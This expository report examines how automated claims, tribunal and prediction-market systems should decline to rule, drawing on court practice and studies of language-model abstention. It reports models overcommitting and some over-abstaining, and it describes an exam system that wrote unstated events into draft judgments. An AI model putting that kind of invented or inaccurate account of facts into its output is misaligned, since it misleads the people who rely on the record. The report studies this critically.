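# When automated decision systems should decline to rule

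## What it means for a decision system to decline to rule

An automated decision system is software that settles claims or disputes, such as whether an insurer pays, whether an agency approves a benefit, whether a platform removes a post, or whether a bet on a prediction market has won. A ruling is a decision on the merits of such a case. When the evidence in the file does not justify either answer, the system can decline to rule, which machine-learning researchers call abstention or the reject option. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, traces the idea to Chow's 1957 rule for character recognition, under which a machine declines to name a character when no candidate is probable enough. Declining to decide a claim has more serious consequences than declining to read a smudged letter, because it leaves the money with one of the parties, and the system's designer must decide in advance which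 one.

### Four ways of not ruling

A policyholder files a $3,000 storm-damage claim for her kitchen ceiling, which she writes came down when rain got in through the roof. A builder has already replaced the ceiling, and the only surviving photograph of the damage, taken on a phone, is so blurry that the brown patch in it could be a water stain or a shadow. If the insurer's software neither pays nor denies the claim on the merits, it has four options left.

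The system can annul the claim, treating it as void and returning both sides, as far as possible, to where they stood before. The insurer pays nothing and records no claim against her, and she may file again. But she has already paid the builder, so she is still $3,000 short. Annulling a bet spreads the loss differently, because both sides get their stakes back and the person who would have won goes without the winnings.

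When the evidence does not settle a case, a decision system can apply a default rule, fixed in advance, that determines who loses. If the rule is that unproved claims fail, the policyholder bears the $3,000 loss. The insurer pays instead if claims under $5,000 succeed unless disproved, and it will probably recover the money through everybody's premiums.

Escalation passes the case to another decision-maker, in this case a human claims adjuster, who decides who bears the loss. Until then, the insurer pays for the adjuster's time and the policyholder goes without the money.

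Postponement keeps the case open while the insurer asks for more evidence, such as the builder's invoice. Meanwhile, the claimant bears the whole loss. If nobody sets a deadline, postponing has much the same effect as denying the claim, except that she has no decision to appeal.

Someone bears the loss under all four, at least for a while, so declining is never neutral. The default is a hybrid, because the system does not know whether rain brought the ceiling down, yet one side ends up with the money, as it would after a ruling. Courts do this through the burden of proof, the rule that determines which party loses if a fact is not proved. Lord Hoffmann, then a judge in the United Kingdom's highest court, said in *In re B (Children)* in 2008, "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden fails to prove the fact, the court treats it as not having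 happened.

### An unproved claim is not a false one

A denial by default looks the same to the policyholder as a finding that she made the damage up, but the insurer should record the two differently. A default denial should be withdrawn if the invoice turns up, while a finding of fabrication might justify a fraud inquiry. Some statutes make this distinction explicit. India's current evidence law, as reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 2(1)(h) in Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023* (2023), calls a fact "not proved" when it is neither proved nor disproved.

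*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable test for when finding nothing justifies a "no". The record searched must be complete for the question asked. Suppose the insurer looks for a storm on the date in the claim and finds none. If it searched the full log of every weather station in the district, it can conclude that there was no storm. If it read only the first twenty search results, or a full log for the next district, the answer is still unknown.

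Language models often miss this. Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of cases. Within each pair, the question and the listed facts were identical and only the completeness of the record differed, so the right answer was "no" for one case and "unknown" for the other. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" in 37 percent of the cases where "unknown" was right, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41 percent and Gemma-4-12B in 76 percent. This error is overcommitment, which means ruling when the evidence does not permit it. The opposite error, over-abstention, was rarer, at 22, 12 and 1 percent respectively.

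The models did worst when the type of source only implied that a record was partial. Across the main sets of instructions, no model got more than 28 percent of those cases right, though each got at least 82 percent right on the matching complete records. Telling a model to prefer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Qwen's overcommitment fell from 27 to 13 percent, but its over-abstention rose from 13 to 31 percent.

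These are small or inexpensive models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models available in late 2026. But a firm processing millions of claims might well choose models like these to save money. A model that makes this error there treats "we found no record of a storm" as "there was no storm", and rules against the claimant when the claim should have stayed open.

### Four reasons, four remedies

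The blurry photograph is a case of missing evidence, and the natural remedy is to gather more, such as the invoice, a sharper picture or a statement from the builder. Three other situations can look similar to an outside observer.

Suppose instead that two surveyors inspected the ceiling, and one blamed the storm while the other blamed an old leaking pipe. The system should then report the conflict, with both findings, to whoever has to act on it. Xu argues that searching for more evidence cannot resolve this kind of case, because nothing was missing. That is a little too strong, since a third, better survey sometimes does settle such a dispute, and Xu grants that better sources or later information can justify picking a side. But a system that responds to every doubt by requesting more documents will keep the policyholder busy without getting closer to an answer.

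A system may also decline to rule because the question is defective. For example, a policy might cover "the garage" when the property has two. Even a sharp photograph can't show which one the policy covers. If no fair reading of the wording identifies one of them, the system should annul the claim so that the question can be asked again in terms that have an answer.

The last reason is lack of authority, which may apply even when the evidence is perfect. For example, the photograph is sharp and the cause is obvious, but the sum exceeds what the insurer lets its software approve, or another body has to decide first. The system should then escalate the case, even if its confidence is high.

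AI models detect some of these defects far more readily than others. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered answerable questions about images and documents in various ways so that the right response was to decline. They reported results by type of alteration for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had warned about the consequences of wrong answers. On long documents, the model declined 86 percent of the time when the relevant evidence was removed, and 38 percent when a contradiction was planted. On science questions with pictures, it declined 78 percent of the time when the question itself made no sense, 43 percent when the picture was blurred, darkened or obscured, and 26 percent when parts of it were masked or cropped away. Some of these groups are small (60 questions in the blurred group), and the model dates from 2025. Still, the pattern fits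 poorly with the ceiling claim, because Sonnet 4.5 tended to decline when something was plainly absent or absurd, and to attempt an answer when the picture was poor.

### When one label covers all four

Many systems give a single output, such as "uncertain", "unresolved" or "not approved", for every case they do not decide in the claimant's favor. The person reading it has to guess which remedy applies.

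The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which pays households for disaster losses, found roughly 1.7 million applicants ineligible from 2016 through 2018, according to *Disaster Assistance* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The most common reasons included failing to submit supporting evidence and failing to make contact with the inspector, neither of which shows that a house was undamaged. FEMA nonetheless worded these decisions as denials, with the phrase "ASSISTANCE NOT APPROVED", and did not state explicitly that they could change.

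GAO's *Disaster Assistance* also describes a woman in North Carolina who had a tree fall through her roof. She threw FEMA's letter away in anger, believing that the agency had turned her down. FEMA staff explained that she needed to claim from her insurance company first. Her case was for the insurer to decide first, but the letter read like a ruling on the merits. State, local and charity officials told the auditors that survivors may give up because they take the letter for a final denial. The officials' testimony is not a count of those who gave up, but FEMA accepted their explanation. Since December 2022 its letters have listed what it has approved, what it has not currently approved, and what the applicant can do next. The confusion may persist, since in June 2025 FEMA (2025) was still advising storm survivors that a "not approved" letter "may not be a denial or final decision".

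An insurer that misjudges why its software declined to rule will choose the wrong remedy. If the photograph was too blurry and the insurer escalates the claim, the adjuster receives the same blurry photograph. If the insurer rejects a valid claim only because the amount exceeded the software's limit, the policyholder loses money that an adjuster would have paid.

Some designers have therefore split the label. In April 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus separated questions whose outcome is unclear from questions that were badly posed. In fact-checking, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) offers competing systems four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting/cherry-picking".

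Separate labels help only if the system assigns them correctly. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) reports on a method that gives its reason each time it abstains. Among the cases where it was right to abstain, the method mislabeled 14 percent of the conflicts as insufficient evidence and 19 percent of the insufficient-evidence cases as conflicts. Those error rates seem tolerable compared with a shared label, which gives no reason.

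Other systems cannot decline. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes AI agents that vote on the outcome of a market's question. Every agent must answer YES or NO, whatever the evidence. A 2–1 split triggers escalation, while a 3–0 vote goes through automatically. When the agents' search returns plenty of material but misses the one fact that matters, they answer confidently and wrongly, and if they agree, no person looks at the case. The paper therefore proposes abstention as a third answer.

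### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a system uses its option to decline. Coverage is the share of all cases on which it rules, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The usual aim is to keep selective risk low without giving up too much coverage. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) define both numbers the same way for forecasts in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*.

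Suppose the insurer's software handles ten claims and gives each answer a confidence score: 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58. The answers scored 0.94, 0.74 and 0.58 are wrong. The insurer picks a confidence threshold, and the software declines to rule on any claim where its answer scores below it.

| Threshold | Claims ruled on | Wrong rulings | Coverage | Selective risk |
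|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

A stricter threshold usually lowers selective risk, but not always. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 discards two correct rulings and keeps the confident mistake, so the error rate goes up. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error in a case that the system accepted, such as the claim scored 0.94. A designer can also fix the coverage first and then find the threshold that delivers it, as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes.

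Selective risk excludes the outcomes of declined cases. At a threshold of 0.80, the software declines to rule on three of the ten claims. Suppose the insurer denies any claim the software declines to rule on, and two of those three were valid. The insurer can then report a selective risk of 14 percent, or one error in seven. With the two wrongful denials included, three of the ten claimants got the wrong outcome, as many as if the software had ruled on every claim.

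### Confidence is not strength of evidence

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model assigns to its own answer. If the scores are calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers scored 0.9 are right. The score does not measure the strength of the evidence in the file. A model can give a score of 0.5 when the file is empty or when it contains two detailed surveys that contradict each other.

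High confidence scores can also mislead. Xu gave a panel of three AI models the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" and evidence that human annotators had collected. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but added a caveat about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel could have chosen "conflicting" as its verdict, but it chose "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96.

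Many readers would consider "refutes" a fair ruling in that instance, and nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" label, but the wider result does not depend on this example. On claims with one-sided evidence, the panel's confidence tracked its accuracy well. On the 28 claims where it picked a side although the label was "conflicting", its confidence averaged 0.90, compared with 0.93 for its correct rulings, and was 0.85 or higher on 24 of them. None of the thresholds that Xu tried removed those errors without also removing correct rulings.

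The same problem occurs with images. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported uniformly high confidence on the science questions in their test, whether or not a question had an answer. An insurer that relied on such a score to catch blurry photographs would miss most of them.

Xu recommends separating two jobs that most systems combine, so that one component proposes a verdict and another decides whether the system may issue it. In a trial version, the second component first blocked any one-sided verdict on evidence that a separate check had flagged as mixed, then applied a confidence threshold. Of the verdicts issued, 20.0 percent were wrong, compared with 20.7 percent using the threshold alone at about the same coverage, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

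## Assigning the loss when nothing is proved: how courts do it

A modern judge may admit to not knowing what happened but must still decide who bears the loss. In that case, the judge decides by applying the burden of proof.

### Why a judge may not answer "it is not clear"

The judge in a Roman private lawsuit was usually a citizen rather than an official, and he could withdraw from the case by swearing that the matter was not clear to him (*non liquet*). The writer Aulus Gellius describes doing this in the second century. A man of good character claimed to have lent money to a known cheat, but he had no documents or witnesses. The philosopher Favorinus advised Gellius to believe the better man. Gellius was unwilling either to find against anybody on character alone or to clear the cheat, so he took the oath. The claimant was left with neither his money nor a judgment.

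A Roman statute on extortion by officials, from about 123 BC, let jurors declare a case unclear but fined any juror who did so more than twice in one trial.

Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code of 1804, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or inadequate commits a denial of justice and can face prosecution. The article concerns gaps in the law, but French judges also cannot refuse to decide because the facts are in doubt, since the burden of proof determines which party then loses. Under the Swiss Civil Code of 1907, a judge who finds no applicable statute or custom applies the rule he would make as a legislator.

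The main reason for the ban is that the state forbids people to settle disputes by force. If its courts also refuse to settle them, the parties have no lawful way to end the quarrel. A refusal also leaves the money where it is, so the defendant usually wins in practice, and the judge gives no reasons that a higher court could check. A judge who is allowed to decline may do so because the case is tedious or the defendant is powerful. France also had the ban because a 1790 law had required judges to consult the legislature when they thought a statute needed interpreting, which delayed cases and drew politicians into individual lawsuits.

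### The nuclear weapons opinion

International law has no legislature to fill its gaps, and lawyers disagree about whether its courts may decline to rule. Their debate centers on an advisory opinion that the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave in July 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered that the threat or use of these weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but said it could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph of the opinion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven opponents thought such weapons unlawful in every case.

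Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who dissented, argued that a court should not declare the law unclear. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin defended the answer because the Court was giving advice, but he accepted that it would have had to decide a dispute between two states. Judge Gilbert Guillaume pointed to the default rule that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, which would have settled the matter.

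Vereshchetin's defense is fairly persuasive because no party was waiting for money or territory. But it doesn't help anyone designing a claims system, where someone is always waiting for money.

### Who loses at each stage

Suppose the policyholder with the fallen ceiling sues her insurer for the $3,000. Karnavas explains in *Making Sense of the Standard & Burden of Proof in Hybrid Courts* that lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the court to consider the point at all. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court by the end of the case.

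A claimant who fails to produce enough evidence loses before the other side has to answer. *On the 13th day of Christmas, my true love gave to me* (Esly, 2023) retells the case of Henry Wakelin, whose body was found at night on a railway line near Chiswick, in London, where a footpath crossed the tracks. His widow sued the railway company. The train had not whistled, and the company's watchman worked only by day. But the train's headlights were on, and a person at the crossing could have seen them from more than half a mile away. She had no evidence of how her husband came to be on the line. The company argued that it had no case to answer and called no witnesses, not even the driver, although courts can sometimes hold a party's silence against it. A jury awarded her £800, but the higher courts overturned the award, and in 1886 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, agreed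 with them. Even if the train had struck him on the crossing, there was no evidence that the company's carelessness, rather than his own, was the cause.

If the policyholder gets past this stage, say with the builder's testimony, the insurer can present its own evidence or risk going without it. The court then decides whether the evidence as a whole meets the standard of proof, which lawmakers and judges set higher where a mistaken finding would do more harm. In most civil cases the standard is "more likely than not". American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence before committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

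The result is all or nothing. A judge who thinks it 51 percent likely that the storm brought the ceiling down awards the whole $3,000. At exactly 50 percent, the policyholder gets nothing, because she had the burden of proof.

The insurer may also raise a defense, for example that the policy excludes damage from poor maintenance. American courts generally require the insurer, rather than the policyholder, to prove that an exclusion applies.

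| Stage | What the court asks | Who loses if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's evidence | Could a reasonable person find for her on this evidence? | Policyholder, before the insurer has to answer |
| All the evidence | Did the storm more likely than not cause the damage? | Policyholder |
| Evidence for the exclusion | Is there enough evidence of poor maintenance to consider? | Insurer, on this point |
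| Proof of the exclusion | Did poor maintenance more likely than not cause the damage? | Insurer, on this point |

The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. When the accused pleads self-defense in a criminal trial, Karnavas explains, the defense must first produce some evidence of it. The prosecution must then disprove self-defense beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecutor therefore does not have to refute every conceivable excuse, but the state still loses if reasonable doubt remains.

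The wording of an insurance policy can shift the burden of proof without anyone noticing. If the policy covers "storm damage", the policyholder has to prove there was a storm. If it covers all accidental damage except that caused by poor maintenance, she generally has to prove only an accident, and the insurer has to prove the poor maintenance. If the only evidence is a blurry photograph, she might lose under the first wording and win under the second. A designer who turns such a policy into software has to encode who must prove what, as well as what is covered.

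### The sinking of the *Popi M*

The House of Lords' decision in *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985) is the leading English authority that judges should not choose the best explanation on offer instead of deciding a case on the burden of proof. Judges can be tempted to do so because they dislike deciding cases on the burden.

The *Popi M*, a run-down cargo ship built in 1952, left Rouen in July 1978 carrying bagged sugar to Yemen. On the morning of August 5, in calm seas off Algeria, there was a loud noise, and water poured into the engine room through a hole that ran about two meters up the port side. The ship could have stayed afloat with only the engine room flooded. But an engineer failed to shut a watertight door completely, and the crew had earlier removed valves from the drainage pipes for maintenance, so the water spread to two of the holds. The ship sank that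 evening in deep water.

The ship's owners claimed on a policy that covered "perils of the sea", which include collisions but not a worn-out hull giving way. They blamed a submerged submarine, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. After a 12-day hearing, the trial judge, Bingham, found the submarine theory extremely improbable. But he thought wear and tear had been effectively ruled out, so he accepted the submarine theory and ruled for the owners. The Court of Appeal agreed.

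The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Brandon held, and the other four judges agreed, that the burden of proof stayed on the shipowners throughout. The insurers did not have to prove another cause, or even suggest one. Even after a long inquiry, a judge may still conclude that the cause "remains in doubt", in which case the owners lose.

Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Rhesa Shipping CO SA v. Edmunds*, gives two further reasons. The wreck lay too deep to examine, so the court could not test every possible cause. It was also illogical to find an event extremely improbable and then call it more likely than not.

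Bingham's mistake is easier to see with invented numbers. If the evidence makes a submarine 20 percent likely and wear and tear 5 percent, the other 75 percent belongs to causes that nobody could investigate. A judge who considers only the two theories argued in court will put the submarine at 80 percent (20 out of 25) and find for the owners. If he also counts the unknown causes, the submarine stays at 20 percent and the claim fails. Software that must choose from a fixed list of answers makes the same mistake if its scores have to add up to 100 percent across the list. The AI agents that must vote YES or NO on a prediction market, for instance, have no third option to which they could assign the missing 75 percent.

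Ruling otherwise would let a claimant win by offering the less implausible of two explanations. The outcome may still seem harsh, since the ship had sunk and nobody had shown that its hull wore out.

Courts may still identify a cause by elimination when the list of possible causes is nearly complete. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a cyclist fell from a mountain bike and its handlebar snapped, either causing the fall or as a result of it. The Court of Appeal allowed the judge to reject one explanation and accept the other, because neither was improbable to begin with and there was no serious third explanation. An insurer's software would need to estimate what its list of causes leaves out before reasoning this way.

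### How courts still decline

Courts still dismiss some cases without ruling on the merits. They mostly do so before weighing the evidence, because the case was brought in the wrong form, by the wrong party or too early.

A US federal court that dismisses a case "without prejudice", perhaps because the claimant sued in the wrong court, leaves her free to file again. This resembles annulment and has the same weakness. The dismissal does not usually extend the legal deadline for suing, so if that deadline has passed in the meantime, her new case may be too late.

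A claimant lacks standing if the dispute has not harmed her in a way the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the claims of 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly linked them to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The credit agency had sent 1,853 of these files to outside businesses. Nobody doubted that the alerts were false, but the Court held that the other 6,332 people could not claim damages for them, because an alert that no outsider had read had not concretely harmed them.

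Ripeness concerns whether a dispute has come to court too early. In *Texas v. United States* (1998), Texas wanted a ruling on whether it needed federal approval to place failing school districts under outside managers. The Supreme Court declined to decide because the state had not yet done this to any district and might never do so. In this report's terms, the Court postponed the question, and a definite event would bring it back.

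Courts also pass questions to one another. When a court in an EU country is unsure what a piece of EU law means, it can suspend the case and ask the EU's Court of Justice. A court of last resort generally must ask. The parties typically wait more than a year for the answer, which the national court then applies to decide who wins. The national court can refer only questions of law, so it must resolve any doubt about the facts itself by applying the burden of proof.

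Juries are the main exception to this pattern, because they can fail to decide after hearing everything. In England and the United States, a jury that cannot reach the required agreement "hangs", and the prosecution can usually try again. Until 2026, a Scottish jury could not hang. It had 15 members, and unless at least eight voted guilty, it acquitted the accused with one of two verdicts.

### Scotland's third verdict

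Scottish juries could return "guilty", "not guilty" or "not proven". *Beyond Doubt* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) calls the third verdict an accident of history. In the seventeenth century, juries began to report only whether individual facts were proven, and the judge decided guilt. A jury reclaimed the right to say "not guilty" in 1728, but "not proven" survived alongside it. Both verdicts were acquittals with the same legal effect. Appeal courts discouraged trial judges from explaining any difference between them, and the standard directions told jurors that it made no difference which they chose.

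"Not proven" was therefore a second name for the same default rule, under which the prosecution loses if doubt remains. From 2015 to 2020, it made up 30.5 percent of all jury acquittals and 35.8 percent of those for sexual crimes.

Defenders of Scotland's "not proven" verdict argued that it conveyed useful information. Scots law requires two sources of evidence for each crucial fact. Lord McCluskey, a judge, gave the example of jurors who fully believe a woman's account of rape but find nothing to corroborate it. A verdict of "not guilty" might suggest that they thought she was lying. Defenders also saw "not proven" as a safeguard, because jurors with lingering suspicions could acquit without declaring the accused innocent.

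Critics replied that nobody knew what the message was. Whiteley (2024), in *The Three-Verdict Problem*, counts eight plausible legal meanings. He proposes that jurors should say "guilty" if they believe the accused did it, "not guilty" if they believe the accused did not, and "not proven" otherwise. That definition is clear, but it would strengthen the other main objection, because someone the state had failed to convict would leave court with an official statement that the jury was not convinced of his innocence either.

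The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* reports a mock-jury study of the verdict's effect in practice, run by researchers including Chalmers, Leverick and Munro. In 2018 they assembled 64 juries, totalling 863 jurors, and showed each jury a film, about an hour long, of either a rape trial or an assault trial. Both trials were designed to be finely balanced. The juries then had up to 90 minutes to deliberate. Half could choose among three verdicts and half between two, and the researchers also varied jury size and the majority required.

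Of the 32 juries with three verdicts available, 26 acquitted, 24 with "not proven" and two with "not guilty". The number of convictions did not differ significantly between the two groups of juries, though with so few juries only a very large difference would have been significant. But individual jurors were significantly less likely to favor "guilty" when "not proven" was available, both before and after deliberating. When the researchers analyzed the two trials separately, this difference among jurors was significant only for the assault.

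The third verdict seems to have changed some decisions that should legally have been the same without it. No one can tell whether the changes were improvements, because a fictional trial has no true answer to compare with. The third verdict could have saved innocent people from conviction or helped guilty ones escape it.

Seventy percent of jurors in the study thought "not proven" was the right verdict if the jury believed the accused was guilty but the evidence fell short. Others used it to end an argument, and one asked a researcher whether it meant that the jury had split in half. Chalmers and colleagues also drew on interviews with people, most of them rape complainants, whose cases had ended in a "not proven" verdict. The interviewees did not generally find the verdict's message comforting, and one compared it to failing a test by a single percentage point.

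Some lawyers thought this was too little evidence for reform. John Scott QC told Scottish Legal News, in *Lawyers sound note of caution over political moves to abolish ‘not proven’*, that the study rested on "rather small numbers" and trials that lasted only an hour. Lorimer, in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform*, pointed out that in the rape trial three juries convicted when "not proven" was available and only one did when it was not. Four convictions are too few to show an effect in either direction, but he was right that the jury results do not fit the claim that a third verdict means fewer convictions.

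The Scottish Parliament abolished the not proven verdict in the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, which it passed on September 17, 2025. The change took effect for new trials on January 1, 2026, as the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* had announced. On the same date, the majority needed to convict rose from eight jurors to ten. The old verdict remained available in trials that had begun by then, meaning that the clerk had read the charges to the jury or, in trials without a jury, the first witness had sworn the oath, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025).

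Worries about wrongful convictions led to the higher majority. The Law Society of Scotland, which had wanted to keep the third verdict, noted that ten out of 15 is still well short of the near-unanimity that English courts require. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, who had campaigned for abolition, conceded in *Policy Insights* (2025) that no experiment or foreign practice directly shows what the two changes will do together.

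A claims system can still distinguish unproved claims from false ones, despite Scotland's experience with the "not proven" verdict. That verdict had no definition and no legal consequence of its own, so jurors and complainants supplied their own meanings. A "not proved" label that keeps a claim open to new evidence has a definition and a consequence of its own.

### Automated tribunals

Researchers in Poland built a label of that kind. The country's National Appeal Chamber hears companies' complaints about how public bodies award contracts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested whether language models could pass the exam for the chamber's members, which includes writing a judgment on a set of facts.

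Their system first checks whether the public body has conceded everything and, if so, discontinues the proceedings. Otherwise it splits the appeal into separate allegations and records the facts and legal provisions behind each one. It marks an allegation "undecidable" if crucial facts are missing or contradictory. For each of the others, it drafts a ruling that upholds the allegation, upholds it in part or dismisses it.

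Karp and colleagues added this label to separate allegations that nobody could assess from those that were legally unfounded. An unfounded allegation leads to dismissal, while an undecidable one would normally lead to a request for more information or an order about evidence. The separation is sensible, but the label still covers both missing and contradictory facts. It can also be only temporary, because if the company never supplies the missing document, the Chamber has to decide by the burden of proof.

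The same system treated doubt differently when it checked formalities, such as whether a representative had attached a power of attorney. If the case description did not mention the point, the system assumed that the company had complied. If the description indicated a defect, the system wrote in the draft judgment that the Chamber had asked the company to fix it and that the company had done so in time, unless the description clearly said otherwise. This is a reasonable shortcut in an exam with tidy, invented facts. In a real tribunal it would put events into the judgment that might never have happened, whereas a default rule should only determine who loses when a fact is missing.

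All three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik) failed the written part. When another AI model graded the written answers, its marks often differed from the official examiners' marks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure is weak evidence about what current models could do. The system's method of sorting cases does not depend on which model runs it.

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, does not let its software make the final decision. In November 2025 the association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence, then check the software's summaries of them. The software analyzes the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references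 to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award.

The AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, still describes the service as one for two-party, documents-only construction cases and advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent. Every case goes to a human arbitrator, however confident the software is, so a confident mistake can't avoid review by passing a threshold. But because every case is handed over, the arbitrator can't tell from the handover which drafts are doubtful.

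*The AI Arbitrator*, an account by the law firm Troutman, describes a system trained on the association's past construction awards. Arbitrators, like judges, must reach a decision, so these awards give a result even where the evidence was thin. A model trained on them may well write up a thin case as confidently as a strong one. If its draft records only that a contractor's claim fails, the arbitrator cannot tell whether the documents refute the claim or merely leave it unproved. The draft would be easier to check if it marked each finding that rests on the burden of proof and named the missing document that could have changed that finding.

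## Annulling and unwinding: how prediction markets do it

When a prediction market's exchange declines to rule, it must still divide the money it holds, because both sides have already paid in. A court that finds a claim unproved, by contrast, can leave the money with the defendant. Trading on prediction markets registered with the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

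### Three ways to divide a dollar

Suppose an exchange runs a market on whether a mayor will resign by June 30. Ana buys "Yes" for $0.20, Ben buys "No" for $0.80, and the exchange holds their dollar. If the mayor resigns in time, the exchange resolves the market as Yes and Ana gets the dollar. Otherwise, Ben gets it. Before the market resolves, either can sell their position to somebody else, and the current price of Yes is a rough estimate of the probability that the mayor will resign in time.

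On June 29 the mayor hands in a resignation letter and withdraws it an hour later. The market's rules do not cover this, and Yes last traded at $0.35. If the exchange decides not to rule, there are three ways it can divide the dollar between Yes and No holders.

| Method | Ana receives | Ben receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $0.20 | $0.80 | Neither gains or loses |
| Equal split | $0.50 | $0.50 | Ana gains $0.30, Ben loses $0.30 |
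| Last price | $0.35 | $0.65 | Ana gains $0.15, Ben loses $0.15 |

A refund favors whoever was about to lose. An equal split favors whoever holds the cheaper side, which traders thought less likely to win. Settling at the last price favors whoever the market has been moving toward, and the result depends heavily on which trade counts as the last.

The refund comes closest to annulment in the ordinary sense, but it becomes awkward once contracts change hands. Suppose Ana had already sold her contract to Cleo for $0.35. Cleo and Ben have now paid $1.15 between them, but the exchange holds only $1. The missing $0.15 is Ana's profit, which the exchange must either take back from her or cover itself. Under an equal split or a last-price settlement, the payouts always total $1, however often the contract has changed hands.

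The method also affects prices before anything goes wrong. Suppose traders think there is a 10 percent chance of a Yes ruling, a 70 percent chance of a No ruling and a 20 percent chance of no ruling. Under an equal split, a Yes contract is worth 0.10 × $1 plus 0.20 × $0.50, or $0.20, which is twice the chance of a Yes. Under a refund, a buyer who pays *x* gets *x* back if there is no ruling, so the fair price solves *x* = 0.10 + 0.20*x*, which gives $0.125. This price can still be read as a probability, namely the chance of a Yes given that the exchange issues a ruling (10 out of 80).

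An equal split pulls every price toward 50 cents instead. It also gives traders a reason to bet on very unlikely outcomes in badly worded markets, as they did on Augur, an early blockchain-based exchange.

### When the question fails

On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities and earn scores instead of buying contracts, so the platform can unwind a question simply by leaving it unscored. A forecaster may still lose prize money, because tournament prizes depend on the scores.

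Since 2023, the platform has labeled unscored questions either "Ambiguous" or "Annulled". "Ambiguous" is for unclear outcomes, such as when news reports conflict or the expected data source has shut down. "Annulled" is for badly posed questions, whose wording did not cover what happened or whose assumptions turned out to be false. One question asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, but Facebook had already done so before the question opened. The platform resolved it as ambiguous, though "Annulled" would fit better under the current definitions, since nobody doubted the facts.

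Metaculus justifies annulment on grounds of fairness. If two forecasters read a question carefully and reach different, reasonable interpretations, a ruling gives one of them a poor score through no fault of their own. But Metaculus tries to avoid annulling questions. If a data source disappears, the administrators look for an equivalent. For questions that might rank among the most important 1 percent, the platform can appoint a Resolution Council in advance, a person or group who will decide the outcome.

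Some annulments are planned. A forecaster can give one probability of a recession if the central bank raises interest rates and another if it doesn't. Once the bank decides, the platform annuls the forecast whose condition did not come true and later scores the other. This method deliberately relies on the arithmetic of the refund, because a forecast that counts only if its condition holds estimates the chance of a recession in exactly those cases.

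Metaculus demands stronger evidence of a flaw in a question's wording if someone first points it out after the question has closed. This is sensible, since a forecaster who is about to score badly has an incentive to find an ambiguity. But an insurer could not copy the rule unchanged. Few policyholders study a policy's wording before they need to make a claim, so a late complaint is weak evidence of opportunism.

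Metaculus also warns against questions that can realistically end only in Yes or in annulment. Suppose a question asks whether two governments have signed a secret treaty. If somebody leaks the treaty, the answer is Yes. If nobody does, no one can show that the treaty doesn't exist, and the platform annuls the question. A forecaster who thinks a treaty is 5 percent likely does better to enter 99 percent, because the forecast will be scored only if the treaty leaks. The published forecast therefore ends up near 99 percent and contains no information about whether the treaty exists. In a market that refunds annulled trades, someone who bought No could lose money or get it back, but could never make a profit.

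The solution is to add a default rule, such as "No, unless the text of a treaty or an official confirmation appears by December 31". The question then becomes whether proof will appear, and forecasters can be right or wrong about that. The default may tilt the question heavily toward No, but the platform accepts some tilt if the question has a clear route to each answer.

### Polymarket's vote and the president's jacket

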